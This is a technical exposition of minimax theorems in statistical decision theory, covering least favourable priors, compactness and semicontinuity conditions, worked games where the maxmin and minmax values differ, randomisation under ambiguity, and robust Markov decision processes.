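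The real line is not compact, so estimating a normal mean seems to violate the assumption that the set of actions is compact. We can fix this by adding one more action, "∞", with infinite loss. The rules "always announce n" then converge to "always announce ∞" as n grows. No rule with finite expected loss uses the added action with positive probability, so adding it does not affect the choice of rule.

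If the loss is lower semicontinuous in the action, the expected loss of a rule is lower semicontinuous in Le Cam's sense. It is also linear in the rule, as for any randomised decision. Kneser's theorem then applies, with the decision maker's set of rules as the compact set. This gives Delatte's Proposition 2.3: for *any* convex set of priors, the maxmin and minmax values are equal, and some rule attains the minmax value.

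The prior set does not have to be closed or bounded in any sense. It may contain every prior on the real line, including those that put all their probability on a single θ. The worst-case expected loss of a rule is then its highest risk at any θ, and the proposition becomes a minimax theorem for Wald's rule, although it does not guarantee that a least favourable prior exists.

### A normal mean with no least favourable prior

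Suppose the adversary may choose any prior for the normal mean. Under the prior N(0, τ²), announcing cX has an expected loss of c² + (1 − c)²τ², which is smallest at c = τ²/(1 + τ²). No other rule does better, because the Bayes estimate under squared error is the mean of θ given X, and for a normal prior that mean is a multiple of X. Substituting the best c gives the Bayes risk

τ²/(1 + τ²).

| Standard deviation τ | Bayes rule | Bayes risk | Probability that θ lies between −10 and 10 |
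|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5X | 0.5 | nearly 1 |
| 10 | 0.9901X | 0.9901 | 0.683 |
| 100 | 0.9999X | 0.9999 | 0.080 |
| 1,000 | 0.999999X | 0.999999 | 0.008 |

The Bayes risks approach 1, so the maxmin value is at least 1. Announcing X has risk 1 at every θ, so the minmax value is at most 1. Both values are therefore 1, and announcing X is a worst-case rule.

No prior attains this value. To see why, let m(x) be the density of X when θ comes from a prior P. Delatte uses an identity that gives the Bayes risk of P as

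1 − ∫ m′(x)²/m(x) dx.

The integral is the *Fisher information* of m, which is zero only if m is constant. A probability density cannot be constant over the whole real line, because it would integrate to zero or infinity. The Fisher information is therefore positive, so every Bayes risk is below 1. For the prior N(0, τ²), X has variance 1 + τ² and the Fisher information is 1/(1 + τ²), which agrees with the table.

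So the game has a value and a worst-case rule but no saddle point. The earlier example, in which the chance of rain could be anything up to but not including 0.5, also lacked a saddle point until we added the missing prior. Here there is no suitable prior to add, because the priors N(0, τ²) flatten out as τ grows, and a uniform distribution over the whole real line would have infinite total probability. This matters little in practice, since at τ = 10 the expected loss from announcing X is less than 0.01 above that of the Bayes rule. If θ is known to lie in a bounded interval, a least favourable prior exists.

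### Compactness on the prior side

A set of priors is *tight* if, for every ε > 0, a single compact set of states has probability above 1 − ε under all of the priors. The set of all priors N(0, τ²) is not tight, because any bounded interval has probability close to zero when τ is large. The set of priors under which θ² averages at most 1 is tight, because each prior gives probability at most 1/K² to |θ| > K.

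By Prohorov's theorem, a tight, weakly closed set of priors is compact under weak convergence. Grünwald and Dawid use this to prove their Theorem 6.1, by which the game has a value and a least favourable prior exists if Γ is convex, tight and weakly closed, and each decision's loss is bounded above and upper semicontinuous in the state. Like its finite-state counterpart, Theorem 5.1, it allows randomised decisions and does not guarantee that any decision minimises the worst-case expected loss.

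Infinitely many states are therefore not a problem in themselves. Suppose a forecaster has to announce a chance of rain every day forever, and the squared error on day t counts with weight 1/2ᵗ. A state is an infinite sequence of wet and dry days. If we treat two sequences as close when they agree for a long initial stretch, the sequences form a compact set, so every set of priors over them is tight. The total loss is continuous because distant days have little weight. If the forecaster knows only that each day's chance of rain, given the weather so far, lies between 0.2 and 0.7, the possible priors form a convex, weakly closed set, so Theorem 6.1 applies. Under the least favourable prior, each day has a 0.5 chance of rain, independently of the others, and the value is 0.25, as in the one-day game.

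The bound on the loss matters because a rare state can contribute a large part of the expected loss. Suppose the states are the whole numbers n = 1, 2, 3, …, and a decision has loss n in state n. Under a prior that gives probability 1 − 1/k to state 1 and 1/k to state k + 1, the expected loss is exactly 2 for every k. As k grows, these priors converge weakly to certainty that n = 1, where the loss is only 1. The expected loss drops from 2 to 1 in the limit, so it is not upper semicontinuous in the prior.

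### Unbounded losses

Logarithmic loss is unbounded, so Theorem 6.1 does not cover it. Suppose Jaynes's die has no highest face, so the outcome n can be any whole number from 1 up, and its mean is known to be 2. The forecast q(n) = 1/2ⁿ has loss n log 2 on the outcome n, so its expected loss is 2 log 2, about 1.386, under every prior with mean 2. This makes q an equaliser. Since q also has mean 2, (q, q) is a saddle point by the same argument as for the ordinary die.

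This game has an unbounded loss, and its prior set is not weakly closed. The priors in the last example all have mean 2, but their limit has mean 1. Grünwald and Dawid prove three more theorems that can handle such cases.

Suppose P* has the largest Bayes risk of any prior in Γ, and a* is a Bayes decision under P*. By Theorem 6.2, (P*, a*) is a saddle point if, for every other prior P in Γ, the line from P to P* can be extended slightly beyond P*, possibly outside Γ, and the Bayes risk is differentiable along that line at P*. Along the line, the expected loss of a* is linear, never falls below the Bayes risk and equals it at P*, so it is the tangent there. The Bayes risk does not rise from P* towards P, so the tangent does not either, and the expected loss of a* is no greater under P than under P*.

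In the earlier forecasting game with p between 0.6 and 0.9, this tangent is the expected loss of the forecast 0.6, which has the same slope as the Bayes risk at p = 0.6, namely −0.2. If the loss is instead 1 for a wrong answer, the Bayes risk has a corner at p = 0.5. There are many Bayes decisions at that prior, and each gives a different line that touches the corner. Some of these lines rise towards other priors.

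The theorem does not cover the die with no highest face. If P gives large outcomes much higher probabilities than q does, any extension of the line beyond q would make some probabilities negative. Theorem 6.3 replaces differentiability with a continuity condition on Bayes decisions. Whenever a sequence of priors in Γ converges weakly and their Bayes risks are bounded below, the limit must have a Bayes decision whose expected loss, under every prior in Γ, is at most the lower limit of the expected losses of suitable Bayes decisions along the sequence. If this condition holds, Γ is convex, every prior in Γ has a Bayes decision and a finite Bayes risk, and some P* attains a finite maximum Bayes risk, then a saddle point exists.

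The proof mixes a small amount λ of another prior P into P* and takes a Bayes decision a_λ under the mixture. The average loss of a_λ under the mixture is at most the maximum Bayes risk, because no prior in Γ has a larger Bayes risk. Its loss under P* is at least that maximum, because no decision has a smaller loss under P*. So its loss under P cannot exceed its loss under P*. As λ shrinks to zero, the loss under P* falls to the maximum Bayes risk, and the continuity condition then implies that a Bayes decision under P* has loss at most that maximum under P.

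With logarithmic loss and countably many outcomes, the continuity condition holds, so Theorem 6.3 applies to the die with no highest face. If Γ is tight, Theorem 6.4 applies even when no prior attains the maximum. The game then has a value and a worst-case decision, but it may have no least favourable prior.

For example, suppose we also know that n² averages 7. Under q it averages 6, so q is no longer in Γ. The adversary can still come close to q by putting probability 1/k² on the outcome k for some large k. This adds 1 to the average of n² but only 1/k to the mean, and a slight adjustment of the other probabilities restores both constraints. The Bayes risks of such priors approach 2 log 2, but no prior in Γ reaches it, because q is the only distribution with mean 2 and that much entropy. Γ therefore has no least favourable prior. The forecast q still has the smallest worst-case loss, since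 it loses exactly 2 log 2 under every prior in Γ.

Adding q to this prior set would restore the saddle point, but replacing a prior set by its weak closure is not always safe. Grünwald and Dawid consider the set of distributions on the real line that have a density, mean 0 and variance 1. The weak closure of this set includes the distribution that puts probability 1/2 on each of −1 and 1. That distribution has no density, its entropy is minus infinity, and no density forecast is a Bayes forecast under it.

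### Combining the two sides

Under the conditions of Proposition 2.3, the maxmin and minmax values are equal and a worst-case rule exists. Delatte's Proposition 2.7 adds conditions under which a least favourable prior also exists, which gives a saddle point. Take a sequence of priors in Γ whose Bayes risks approach the maxmin value. If some subsequence converges to a prior P* in Γ, and the Bayes risk is upper semicontinuous at P*, then P* is least favourable. The convergence condition is weaker than compactness of Γ, because only one such sequence needs a convergent subsequence.

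Delatte lists several ways to check these requirements under weak convergence. If Γ is weakly closed, the requirement on the sequence holds when the set of states is compact, when Γ is tight, or when some sequence of priors with Bayes risks approaching the maxmin value is tight. For instance, suppose the forecasting game has further states 2, 3, 4, … in which every forecast has zero loss. The set of all priors is then not tight, but the prior that puts equal weight on states 0 and 1 is still least favourable, because the adversary has no reason to use the extra states. Repeating this prior gives a tight sequence.

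The Bayes risk is upper semicontinuous in the prior if every rule's risk is bounded and upper semicontinuous in θ. Estimating a normal mean does not meet this condition, because the rule "always announce 0" has unbounded risk θ². Suppose a prior puts probability 1/k² on θ = k and the rest on θ = 0. The rule's expected loss is 1 for every k, but it is 0 under the priors' weak limit, which puts all its probability on θ = 0.

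The Bayes risk can still be upper semicontinuous, because it depends only on the best rules. Delatte shows that this holds if there is a smaller class of rules with bounded, upper semicontinuous risks that contains, for every prior, rules whose expected loss is arbitrarily close to the Bayes risk. For the normal mean, the class contains rules that estimate the mean as X when X is large and differ from X by a bounded amount otherwise. Suppose priors Pₙ converge weakly to P, and choose a rule in the class whose expected loss under P is within ε of the Bayes risk of P. The Bayes risk of Pₙ is at most this rule's expected loss under Pₙ, whose upper limit is at most its expected loss under P. So the upper limit of the Bayes risks of Pₙ is at most ε above the Bayes risk of P. Since ε is arbitrary, the Bayes risk is upper semicontinuous.

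A least favourable prior therefore exists whenever Γ consists of all priors under which the average of some power of |θ| stays within a fixed bound, a result that Donoho and Johnstone first proved in 1994. For example, if Γ consists of all priors under which θ² averages at most 1, announcing X/2 has an expected loss of at most 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 under every prior in Γ. The prior N(0, 1) belongs to Γ, has a Bayes risk of 0.5 and has X/2 as its Bayes rule, so N(0, 1) and X/2 form a saddle point. The bound on θ² lowers the guaranteed loss from 1 to 0.5.

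### Why vague convergence fails, and how it can still help

If Γ is not tight, every sequence of priors still has a subsequence that converges vaguely, but the limit may have total probability below 1, and the Bayes risk, extended to such limits, is usually not upper semicontinuous. For example, as τ → ∞, the Bayes risks of the priors N(0, τ²) rise towards 1, but their vague limit has a Bayes risk of 0 because it assigns no probability to any set of states.

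Delatte proves that the Bayes risk jumps down in the vague limit whenever Γ lets the adversary add an escaping component whose Bayes risk stays above some positive level. For the same reason, a limit with missing probability is almost never optimal for the adversary, who could use the missing probability to cause more loss.

Adding a state "θ = ∞" also gives compactness, but Delatte shows that this is mathematically equivalent to allowing priors whose total probability is less than one, so it does not help either. It is also unclear what it would mean for the adversary to choose an infinite parameter, whereas the extra action "∞" was harmless because no sensible rule uses it.

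Vague convergence still helps in an indirect argument. For the normal mean, Delatte defines

G(P) = Bayes risk of P + (1 − total probability of P).

G adds 1 for each unit of missing probability, because 1 is the risk of announcing X when θ is far away. It equals the Bayes risk for every prior with total probability 1 and is upper semicontinuous under vague convergence, so it attains a maximum on the vague closure of Γ. If a maximising limit has total probability 1 and lies in Γ, it is a least favourable prior. When all priors are allowed, G attains its maximum of 1 only at the limit with zero total probability, which agrees with the finding that no least favourable prior exists.

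The argument succeeds for *sparse* priors, which give θ = 0 probability at least ε, for some fixed ε between 0 and 1, and are otherwise unrestricted. They suit problems in which many of the quantities being estimated are exactly zero. The set is not tight, because the rest of the probability can escape. Suppose that G had its maximum at a limit with missing probability, and let δ* be the decision maker's rule in the corresponding saddle point. If δ* had a risk above 1 at some θ, the adversary would gain by putting the missing probability there instead of collecting 1 per unit. So δ* must have a risk of at most 1 everywhere, and the only such rule is to announce X. But δ* must also be a Bayes rule, and announcing X is not a Bayes rule under any prior, even one with missing probability. Therefore the prior that maximizes G has total probability 1.

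Intuitively, a decision maker who knows that θ is often zero shrinks small measurements towards zero. This lowers the risk near θ = 0 and raises it above 1 at some other values, so the adversary has a reason to keep θ at a finite distance from zero. Bickel and Collins proved in 1983 that a least favourable sparse prior exists under squared error. Delatte extends the result to the loss |a − θ|ᵖ for every p ≥ 1 and shows that any such prior is spread over infinitely many values of θ.

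### Priors with infinitesimal probabilities

Another approach is to enlarge the set of priors. *Nonstandard analysis* extends the real numbers with infinite numbers and *infinitesimals*, positive numbers smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* lets the adversary use priors that may assign infinitesimal probabilities, and rounds the resulting expected losses to the nearest real number. If the adversary may choose any such prior, the maxmin value equals the ordinary minmax value for every convex set of decision rules, and one of these priors attains it, with no assumption of compactness or continuity.

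The proof resembles the step from finitely many priors to all of them in Komiya's proof of Sion's theorem, but it replaces compactness with a property of the nonstandard numbers called *saturation*. For any number v below the minmax value and any finite list of rules, an ordinary prior on finitely many states gives each rule on the list an expected loss above v. Saturation means that if every finite selection from a collection of such requirements can be met, a single nonstandard object meets them all. So one nonstandard prior gives every rule an expected loss above v.

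For the normal mean, the prior N(0, τ²) with infinite τ is least favourable in this sense. Its Bayes risk is 1 − 1/(1 + τ²), which is infinitesimally below 1. More generally, the paper shows that if the minmax value is finite, every worst-case rule comes within an infinitesimal of being a Bayes rule under some nonstandard prior.

Without such priors the two values can be as far apart as possible. In an example from the paper, the state θ and the decision a can be any real numbers. The loss is the distance |θ − a| if that distance is rational, and zero otherwise. The decision maker may randomise over any finite or countable list of numbers.

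Suppose the decision maker commits first. Some number a₀ then has positive probability, and the adversary can choose a θ that differs from a₀ by an arbitrarily large whole number. The expected loss therefore has no upper limit, and the minmax value is infinite. Now suppose the adversary commits first. Put two numbers in the same class if they differ by a rational number. There are uncountably many classes, but an ordinary prior can give positive probability to only countably many. The decision maker can pick a number from a class with probability zero and lose nothing, so the maxmin value is 0.

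This does not contradict Delatte's Proposition 2.3, because the loss is not lower semicontinuous. Decisions at an irrational distance from θ have zero loss and lie arbitrarily close to any decision at a rational distance, so the loss jumps up in the limit. A nonstandard prior closes the gap by spreading infinitesimal probabilities over so many infinitely distant states that no ordinary rule can avoid them all.

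*Finitely additive* priors offer a similar remedy without new numbers. Ordinary probabilities are *countably additive*, which means that the probability that some event in an infinite list of non-overlapping events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. A finitely additive prior has to satisfy this only for finite lists, so it can give each whole number probability zero and the set of all whole numbers probability one. Hable points out that sets of such priors defined by upper limits on expectations are compact without further assumptions, and regards requiring countable additivity as a burden. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* proves that the maxmin and minmax values are equal for these priors whenever all risks are bounded.

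Both kinds of prior leave the minmax value unchanged and raise the maxmin value by giving the adversary more options, but they are hard to use in calculations. Under stronger conditions, very simple priors are enough. The same paper considers parameters in a space that finitely many balls of any given radius can cover, such as a bounded interval, and risks that are Lipschitz, meaning they change at most in proportion to the distance between parameters. The maxmin and minmax values are then equal with ordinary priors, and there is a sequence of priors, each on finitely many parameter values, whose Bayes risks converge to the minmax value.

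## When do the two values differ, and what closes the gap?

If a game fails one of the conditions in the minimax theorems, its maxmin and minmax values may differ. The table lists five small games that each fail one condition.

| Condition that fails | Maxmin value | Minmax value | Change that closes the gap | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex prior set | 0.21 | 0.25 | Mix the priors | 0.25 |
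| Convex set of decisions | 0.5 | 0.7 | Randomise the decision | 0.5 |
| Payoff concave in the prior | 0 | 0.0625 | Draw the prior at random | 0.0625 |
| Compactness | 0 | 1 | Add a limiting decision | 0 |
| Semicontinuity | 1/3 | 3/7 | Change the loss at ties | 0 or 1 |

### Only two priors

Suppose one weather service puts the chance of rain at 0.2, another puts it at 0.7, and the forecaster is sure that one of them is right. With squared error, this is the earlier game with only two priors. Its maxmin value is 0.21 and its minmax value is 0.25. The values differ because an adversary who commits first must reveal which service is right.

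The gap closes if the adversary has to reveal only the odds of each choice. If it chooses 0.7 with probability 0.6 and 0.2 with probability 0.4, the overall chance of rain is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the forecaster can do no better than an expected loss of 0.25. The least favourable prior, 0.5, is an average of the two services' estimates weighted by the adversary's odds, and neither service believes it is the chance of rain.

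### Only two decisions

Now let p be anything from 0.2 to 0.7 again, but suppose the forecaster must say "rain" or "no rain" and loses 1 for a wrong answer. The Bayes risk is at most 0.5, but the expected loss can reach 0.8 for "rain" and 0.7 for "no rain", so without randomising the maxmin value is 0.5 and the minmax value is 0.7. The game with states 0 and 3, in which the loss levelled off at 1, had a gap for a similar reason, since no available decision was a compromise between the two good ones.

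Randomizing with a fair coin provides the compromise and lowers the minmax value to 0.5. This assumes that the adversary must choose p before the coin lands, which economists have debated for decades.

### Regret against the best forecast for the prior

The third game again uses squared error and numerical forecasts, but counts only the forecaster's excess risk over the Bayes risk. For a forecast a, this excess is (a − p)², which is convex in p instead of concave.

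If the adversary reveals p, the forecaster announces it and the excess is zero. If the forecaster moves first, the best choice is the midpoint 0.45, which is 0.25 away from both ends of the range. The maxmin value is therefore 0, and the minmax value is 0.25² = 0.0625.

Unlike in the earlier games, the adversary now gains by randomising. If it tosses a fair coin between p = 0.2 and p = 0.7, the expected excess is

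½(a − 0.2)² + ½(a − 0.7)² = (a − 0.45)² + 0.0625,

so no forecast gets below 0.0625.

The same calculation works for any loss. Suppose the adversary draws the prior P with probability w(P), and let P̄ be the average of the priors under these weights. The expected excess of a decision a is L(P̄, a) minus the average Bayes risk. The best reply is a Bayes decision under P̄, which leaves

H(P̄) − Σ w(P)H(P).

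This is how much the decision maker's expected loss would fall if they knew which prior the adversary had drawn. The adversary picks the weights that make this information most valuable.

Under logarithmic loss, this quantity is the *mutual information* between the prior drawn and the outcome. In noisy communication, a sender chooses one of the distributions P and a receiver sees an outcome drawn from it. The *capacity* of this channel is the largest mutual information that any weights can produce.

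In data compression, the decision maker chooses a distribution q and uses a code designed for it, which takes about −log₂ q(x) bits for the outcome x. If the outcomes follow P, the excess over the Bayes risk is the average number of bits wasted per outcome, called the *redundancy*. By the *redundancy-capacity theorem*, the smallest worst-case redundancy equals the capacity of the channel. Grünwald and Dawid derive this theorem as a special case of a more general result. They turn any decision problem into a "derived game" by using the excess as the loss, and show that, broadly, their minimax theorems hold for the derived game whenever they hold for the original one.

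For the two weather services, the best forecast under this criterion is about 0.445. It wastes 0.191 bits on average whether the chance of rain is 0.2 or 0.7. The adversary forces this loss by choosing 0.7 with probability 0.49.

### Naming the larger number

In the fourth game, the decision maker and the adversary each name a positive whole number, and the decision maker loses 1 if the adversary's number is larger. Both may randomise, so expected loss is linear in each player's probabilities, and the game meets every condition of Sion's theorem except compactness.

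Suppose the adversary commits to naming n with probability 1/2ⁿ. The decision maker can name 10 and lose with probability 1/1,024, or name a larger number and lose even less often. This works against any other distribution too, because the probability that the adversary's number exceeds the decision maker's number a shrinks to zero as a grows. The maxmin value is therefore 0. If the decision maker commits to a distribution first, the adversary can likewise name a number that almost certainly exceeds the decision maker's, so the minmax value is 1 and the gap is the largest possible for a loss between 0 and 1.

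One remedy is to add the decision "∞", which no whole number exceeds. It never loses, so both values become 0. If we instead give "∞" to the adversary alone, both values become 1. An infinite action was harmless in the problem of estimating a normal mean, but here it determines who wins. If the real problem has no such option, the two values really do differ, and whoever moves second wins.

### A loss that jumps both ways

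The last of the five games is due to Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe, who published it in 1957. The state s and the decision a are numbers from 0 to 1. The loss is

- −1, a gain for the decision maker, if a is above s by less than 1/2;
- 0 if a = s or a = s + 1/2;
- 1 otherwise.

Both players may randomise and choose from compact sets. But as a rises past s, the loss jumps from 1 to 0 to −1, so it is neither lower nor upper semicontinuous.

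The adversary can secure 1/3 by picking the states 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability. For example, the decision 1/4 gains 1 against the state 0 and loses 1 against each of the states 1/2 and 1. The adversary cannot secure more. Let m be the probability that its prior assigns to states below 1/2.

- If m is at most 1/3, the decision maker announces 1. This loses 1 only when the state is below 1/2, so the expected loss is at most 1/3.
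- If m is above 1/3, the decision maker announces a number just below 1/2, which gains 1 against every smaller state. If the number is close enough to 1/2, those states have probability at least 1/3, and the expected loss is at most 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

The decision maker can limit the loss to 3/7 by announcing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, but cannot do better. Let r be the probability of announcing 1, and m the probability of announcing a number strictly between 0 and 1/2.

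- If r is at most 4/7, the state 1 costs the decision maker 1 except when they announce 1, so the expected loss is at least 3/7.
- If r is above 4/7 and m is at most 1/7, the state 0 gives an expected loss of at least r − m, which is more than 3/7.
- If r is above 4/7 and m is above 1/7, the adversary picks a state just below 1/2. This costs the decision maker 1 when they announce 1 or a number below that state, which together have probability above 5/7 if the state is close enough to 1/2. The expected loss is then more than 5/7 − 2/7 = 3/7.

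In both arguments, the second mover sometimes does better with a number just below 1/2 than with 1/2 itself. How close the number must be to 1/2 depends on the first mover's probabilities, so a player who commits first cannot exploit the jump in the same way.

Changing the loss at ties closes the gap. If the loss at a tie is −1, the loss function is lower semicontinuous and the value is 0. The decision maker then chooses 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, and the adversary chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the loss at a tie is 1, the loss function is upper semicontinuous and the value is 1, because the decision maker's loss in state 1 is now 1 whatever they announce.

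Another way to close the gap is to require one player to use a distribution with a density, which stops that player from hitting a point exactly. T. Parthasarathy proved in 1970 that games of this type have a value under that restriction. In this game the value is 0 if the restriction applies to the adversary and 1 if it applies to the decision maker. It would be unwise to rely on a model whose value depends so much on exact ties unless such ties can occur.

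### When does the adversary see the coin?

In the game with two decisions, a forecaster who tosses a coin loses 0.5 on average if p is already fixed. If the adversary instead picks p after the coin lands, it picks 0.2 when the forecast is "rain" and 0.7 when it is "no rain", and the forecaster loses (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75 on average. That is worse than always saying "no rain", which loses at most 0.7. Randomising never helps against such an adversary, because the expected loss is an average of the worst-case losses of the separate decisions.

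Grünwald and Dawid assume from the start that Nature takes no account of the decision maker's action. In Bäuerle and Glauner's *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020), by contrast, the controller acts first and Nature chooses a distribution in response. Both sides then have optimal policies that don't randomise, which the paper contrasts with classical zero-sum games.

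The gap also closes for a late adversary, though at a different value. Suppose the adversary commits in advance to a rule for replying, such as "0.2 after 'rain' and 0.7 after 'no rain'". A forecaster who knows the rule says "no rain" and loses 0.7, which is also the most that "no rain" can lose. So the order of commitment makes no difference in either game, and the disagreement is over which game a person faces.

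Economists have discussed this since 1961, when Howard Raiffa objected to the usual reading of Ellsberg's urns. Urn B holds black and red balls in unknown proportion. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on wins with probability one half, whatever the proportion. Raiffa concluded that such a person has no reason to prefer the urn with 50 balls of each colour.

Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, replies that the timing of the toss matters. A coin tossed before the draw provides a hedge only until it lands. If it lands on heads, the person holds an ordinary bet on black, and the chance of winning is still unknown. With the earlier range of 0.3 to 0.7 and prize of $100, the bet is worth only $30 to them under the worst-case rule. They would then trade it for a sure $40, although they valued the coin toss at $50 a moment earlier. A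 coin tossed after the draw to decide which colour wins, by contrast, gives an even chance of winning whichever ball was drawn.

The standard framework of Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann (1963) includes an axiom that makes people indifferent between the two kinds of toss. Saito replaces it with a weaker axiom and uses a single parameter to represent the taste for tossing the coin beforehand. Different values of the parameter can fit either Raiffa's argument or the experimental evidence. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, keep the two sources of uncertainty but reverse the usual order, so the coin lands before the state is settled.

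Ke and Zhang's *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (2020) allows intermediate cases. In its model, a person believes that nature has already chosen a *scenario*, which is a set of priors, and will choose a prior from that scenario after the person moves. Tossing a coin can hedge against the choice of scenario but not against the later choice of prior.

For the forecaster, suppose one scenario contains every p from 0.2 to 0.45 and the other every p from 0.45 to 0.7. In the first, "rain" can lose up to 0.8 and "no rain" up to 0.45. In the second, they can lose up to 0.55 and 0.7. Both pairs average 0.625, so choosing the forecast with a fair coin removes part of the gap between 0.7 and 0.5.

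| When nature chooses p | Always "rain" | Always "no rain" | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the coin lands | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Scenario before, p after | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.625 |
| After the coin lands | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |

A person may also be unsure about the timing. Suppose the forecaster gives probability δ to p being fixed before the toss. If they say "rain" with probability q, for q up to 0.5, the expected worst-case loss is

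δ(0.7 − 0.4q) + (1 − δ)(0.7 + 0.1q) = 0.7 + (0.1 − 0.5δ)q.

The fair coin is best if δ is above 0.2, and always saying "no rain" is best if it is below. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, shows how to identify this kind of belief, that randomising removes the effects of uncertainty, from a person's preferences over sets of options. With urn B, people will pay extra to keep both colours available if they trust the coin to do this, but otherwise they see no advantage in having the choice.

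Experimental evidence is mixed. Experimenters often ask several questions and pay out on one picked at random. That random pick may act as the coin, since a subject who bets on black in one question and on red in another has hedged. In *Randomize at your own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021) found that about half of their ambiguity-averse subjects combined their choices into a single problem, while the other half considered each question separately. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2024), clarifying the decision problem further moved subjects' choices closer to what models of ambiguity aversion predict. The paper presents this as support for the view that people find such behaviour reasonable and do not simply misunderstand the task.

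For an urn that has already been filled, Raiffa's arithmetic is correct, and tossing a coin cannot change the proportion of balls. The same is true for a statistician whose unknown parameter is fixed. Saito points out that the guarantee applies to the plan of tossing the coin and then obeying it. People who reconsider after the toss lose the guarantee, just as the forecaster in the earlier rain example lost the benefit of a plan by solving the problem again after reading the instrument. If the loss is convex in the decision, the dispute has no practical consequence, because there is no reason to randomise.

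### Robust Markov decision processes

The two values can also be equal when the payoff is not even quasi-convex and quasi-concave. The best-known examples involve sequences of decisions. In a *Markov decision process*, the decision maker observes the current situation and takes an action, which brings a loss and determines the probabilities of the next situation. The process is *robust* if those transition probabilities are unknown and an adversary picks them from a given set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a detailed introduction, with rewards in place of losses.

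This example adapts one of Grand-Clément's. Every day a forecaster sees the weather and predicts whether tomorrow's will be the same or different. A correct prediction of "same" scores 0, a correct prediction of "different" scores 1, and a wrong prediction scores −1. The first day is wet. Each later day is wet with the same unknown probability p, independently of the past, and p can be anything from 0 to 1. The daily scores have weights 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, which add up to 1. For now the forecaster must use a *stationary* policy, one that depends only on today's weather.

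If the adversary commits first, its best choice is p = 2/3. After a wet day, both predictions then have an expected loss of 1/3. After a dry day, predicting "different" has an expected gain of 1/3. The expected loss is 1/3 on the first day and 2/9 − 1/9 = 1/9 on each later day, so the maxmin value is 0.1 × 1/3 + 0.9 × 1/9, or about 0.133.

Now suppose the forecaster commits first and predicts "same" after a wet day with probability x. If it rains every day, the loss is 1 − x, which is below 1/3 only if x is above 2/3. If p = 1/3, the loss is 1/3 on each dry day, whatever the forecaster predicts, and x − 1/3 on each wet day, which is above 1/3 when x is above 2/3. So no stationary policy can guarantee a loss below 1/3. Predicting "same" with probability 2/3 every day loses exactly 1/3 whatever p is, so the minmax value is 1/3.

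Sion's theorem does not apply here because p affects both the loss on each day and how often each kind of day occurs. If the forecaster always predicts "different", the loss is 0.8 at p = 0, zero at p = 0.5 and 1 at p = 1, so it is not quasi-concave in p.

The two values become equal if the adversary can choose the chance of rain after a wet day separately from the chance after a dry day. It picks 2/3 after a wet day and 1/3 after a dry day, which gives every prediction on every day an expected loss of 1/3 and raises the maxmin value to 1/3. The minmax value stays at 1/3 because the forecaster's policy still loses exactly 1/3 each day. The payoff is still not quasi-concave, because the adversary can still use the same chance after both kinds of day, and the losses of 0.8, zero and 1 still occur. Sion's conditions are therefore not necessary for equality, although they are sufficient.

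Grand-Clément calls a set of transition probabilities *s-rectangular* if the adversary can choose the probabilities for each situation independently of the others, which resembles the rectangularity condition for sets of priors. Theorem 3.2 in these notes states that the maxmin and minmax values over stationary policies are equal whenever the set is s-rectangular, convex and compact, with finitely many situations and actions. The reason is that the long game breaks up into one-step games:

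1. Start with any guess v(s) of the total future loss from each situation s. In each situation, the immediate loss plus the discounted future loss is linear in the probabilities of the actions and linear in the transition probabilities. Sion's theorem applies to this one-step game, which therefore has a value.
2. Use these values as the next guess. If two guesses differ by at most ε, the next ones differ by at most the discount factor times ε, which is 0.9ε in the example. Repeating the step therefore leads to a unique v* that reproduces itself.
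3. Take a saddle point of each one-step game at v*. Because the set is s-rectangular, the adversary can use all of its one-step choices together.
4. If one player keeps to these choices, the other faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and v* already satisfies the equation that describes the best result in it. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone, so the combined choices form a saddle point of the long game.

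In the original version of the weather example, the third step fails. The one-step games require a chance of rain of 2/3 after a wet day and 1/3 after a dry day, but p has to be the same after both.

If there is a saddle point in stationary policies, memory cannot improve the guarantee. Against the adversary's saddle-point strategy, no policy can achieve a smaller loss than the saddle-point value, because some stationary policy is always optimal in an ordinary Markov decision process. So if a policy with memory has a better guarantee than every stationary one, the two values over stationary policies must differ.

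Grand-Clément uses such a policy in the example with a single p. For the first two days, the forecaster predicts "same" with probability 2/3. From then on, they predict rain every day if the second day was wet and dry weather every day if it was dry. The worst case is p = 0.5, with a loss of about 0.266, compared with 1/3 for the best stationary policy. The loss is lower because the weather gives the forecaster some information about p.

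There are two ways to close the gap. One is to enlarge the adversary's set until it is s-rectangular, which makes the solution easy to compute but includes possibilities that the forecaster has ruled out. The other is to let the forecaster use memory and the adversary draw p at random. A random choice between plans with memory is equivalent to another such plan, so expected loss is linear in each player's randomisation. The set of plans is compact and the loss is continuous, so the two values are equal by Kneser's theorem, at no more than 0.266. A forecaster who is confident that the days are independent should prefer the second way, if they can manage the computation. However, Grand-Clément shows that without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

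An s-rectangular set must also be convex to guarantee that the two values are equal. Suppose one of two actions leads to a good situation and the other to a bad one, but the forecaster doesn't know which is which. If the adversary commits first, the forecaster learns which action is good and never visits the bad situation. But if the forecaster must first commit to a stationary policy, the best option is to toss a coin, which leads to the bad situation half the time. Adding mixtures of the two possibilities to the set closes the gap, as it did for the two weather services.

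Convexity is unnecessary if the adversary can choose the transition probabilities separately for each *action* in each situation. It can then choose the most harmful reply to every action in advance, so it gains nothing by moving second, and the decision maker has no reason to randomise. The forecaster was in this position when facing a rule for replying to "rain" and "no rain".

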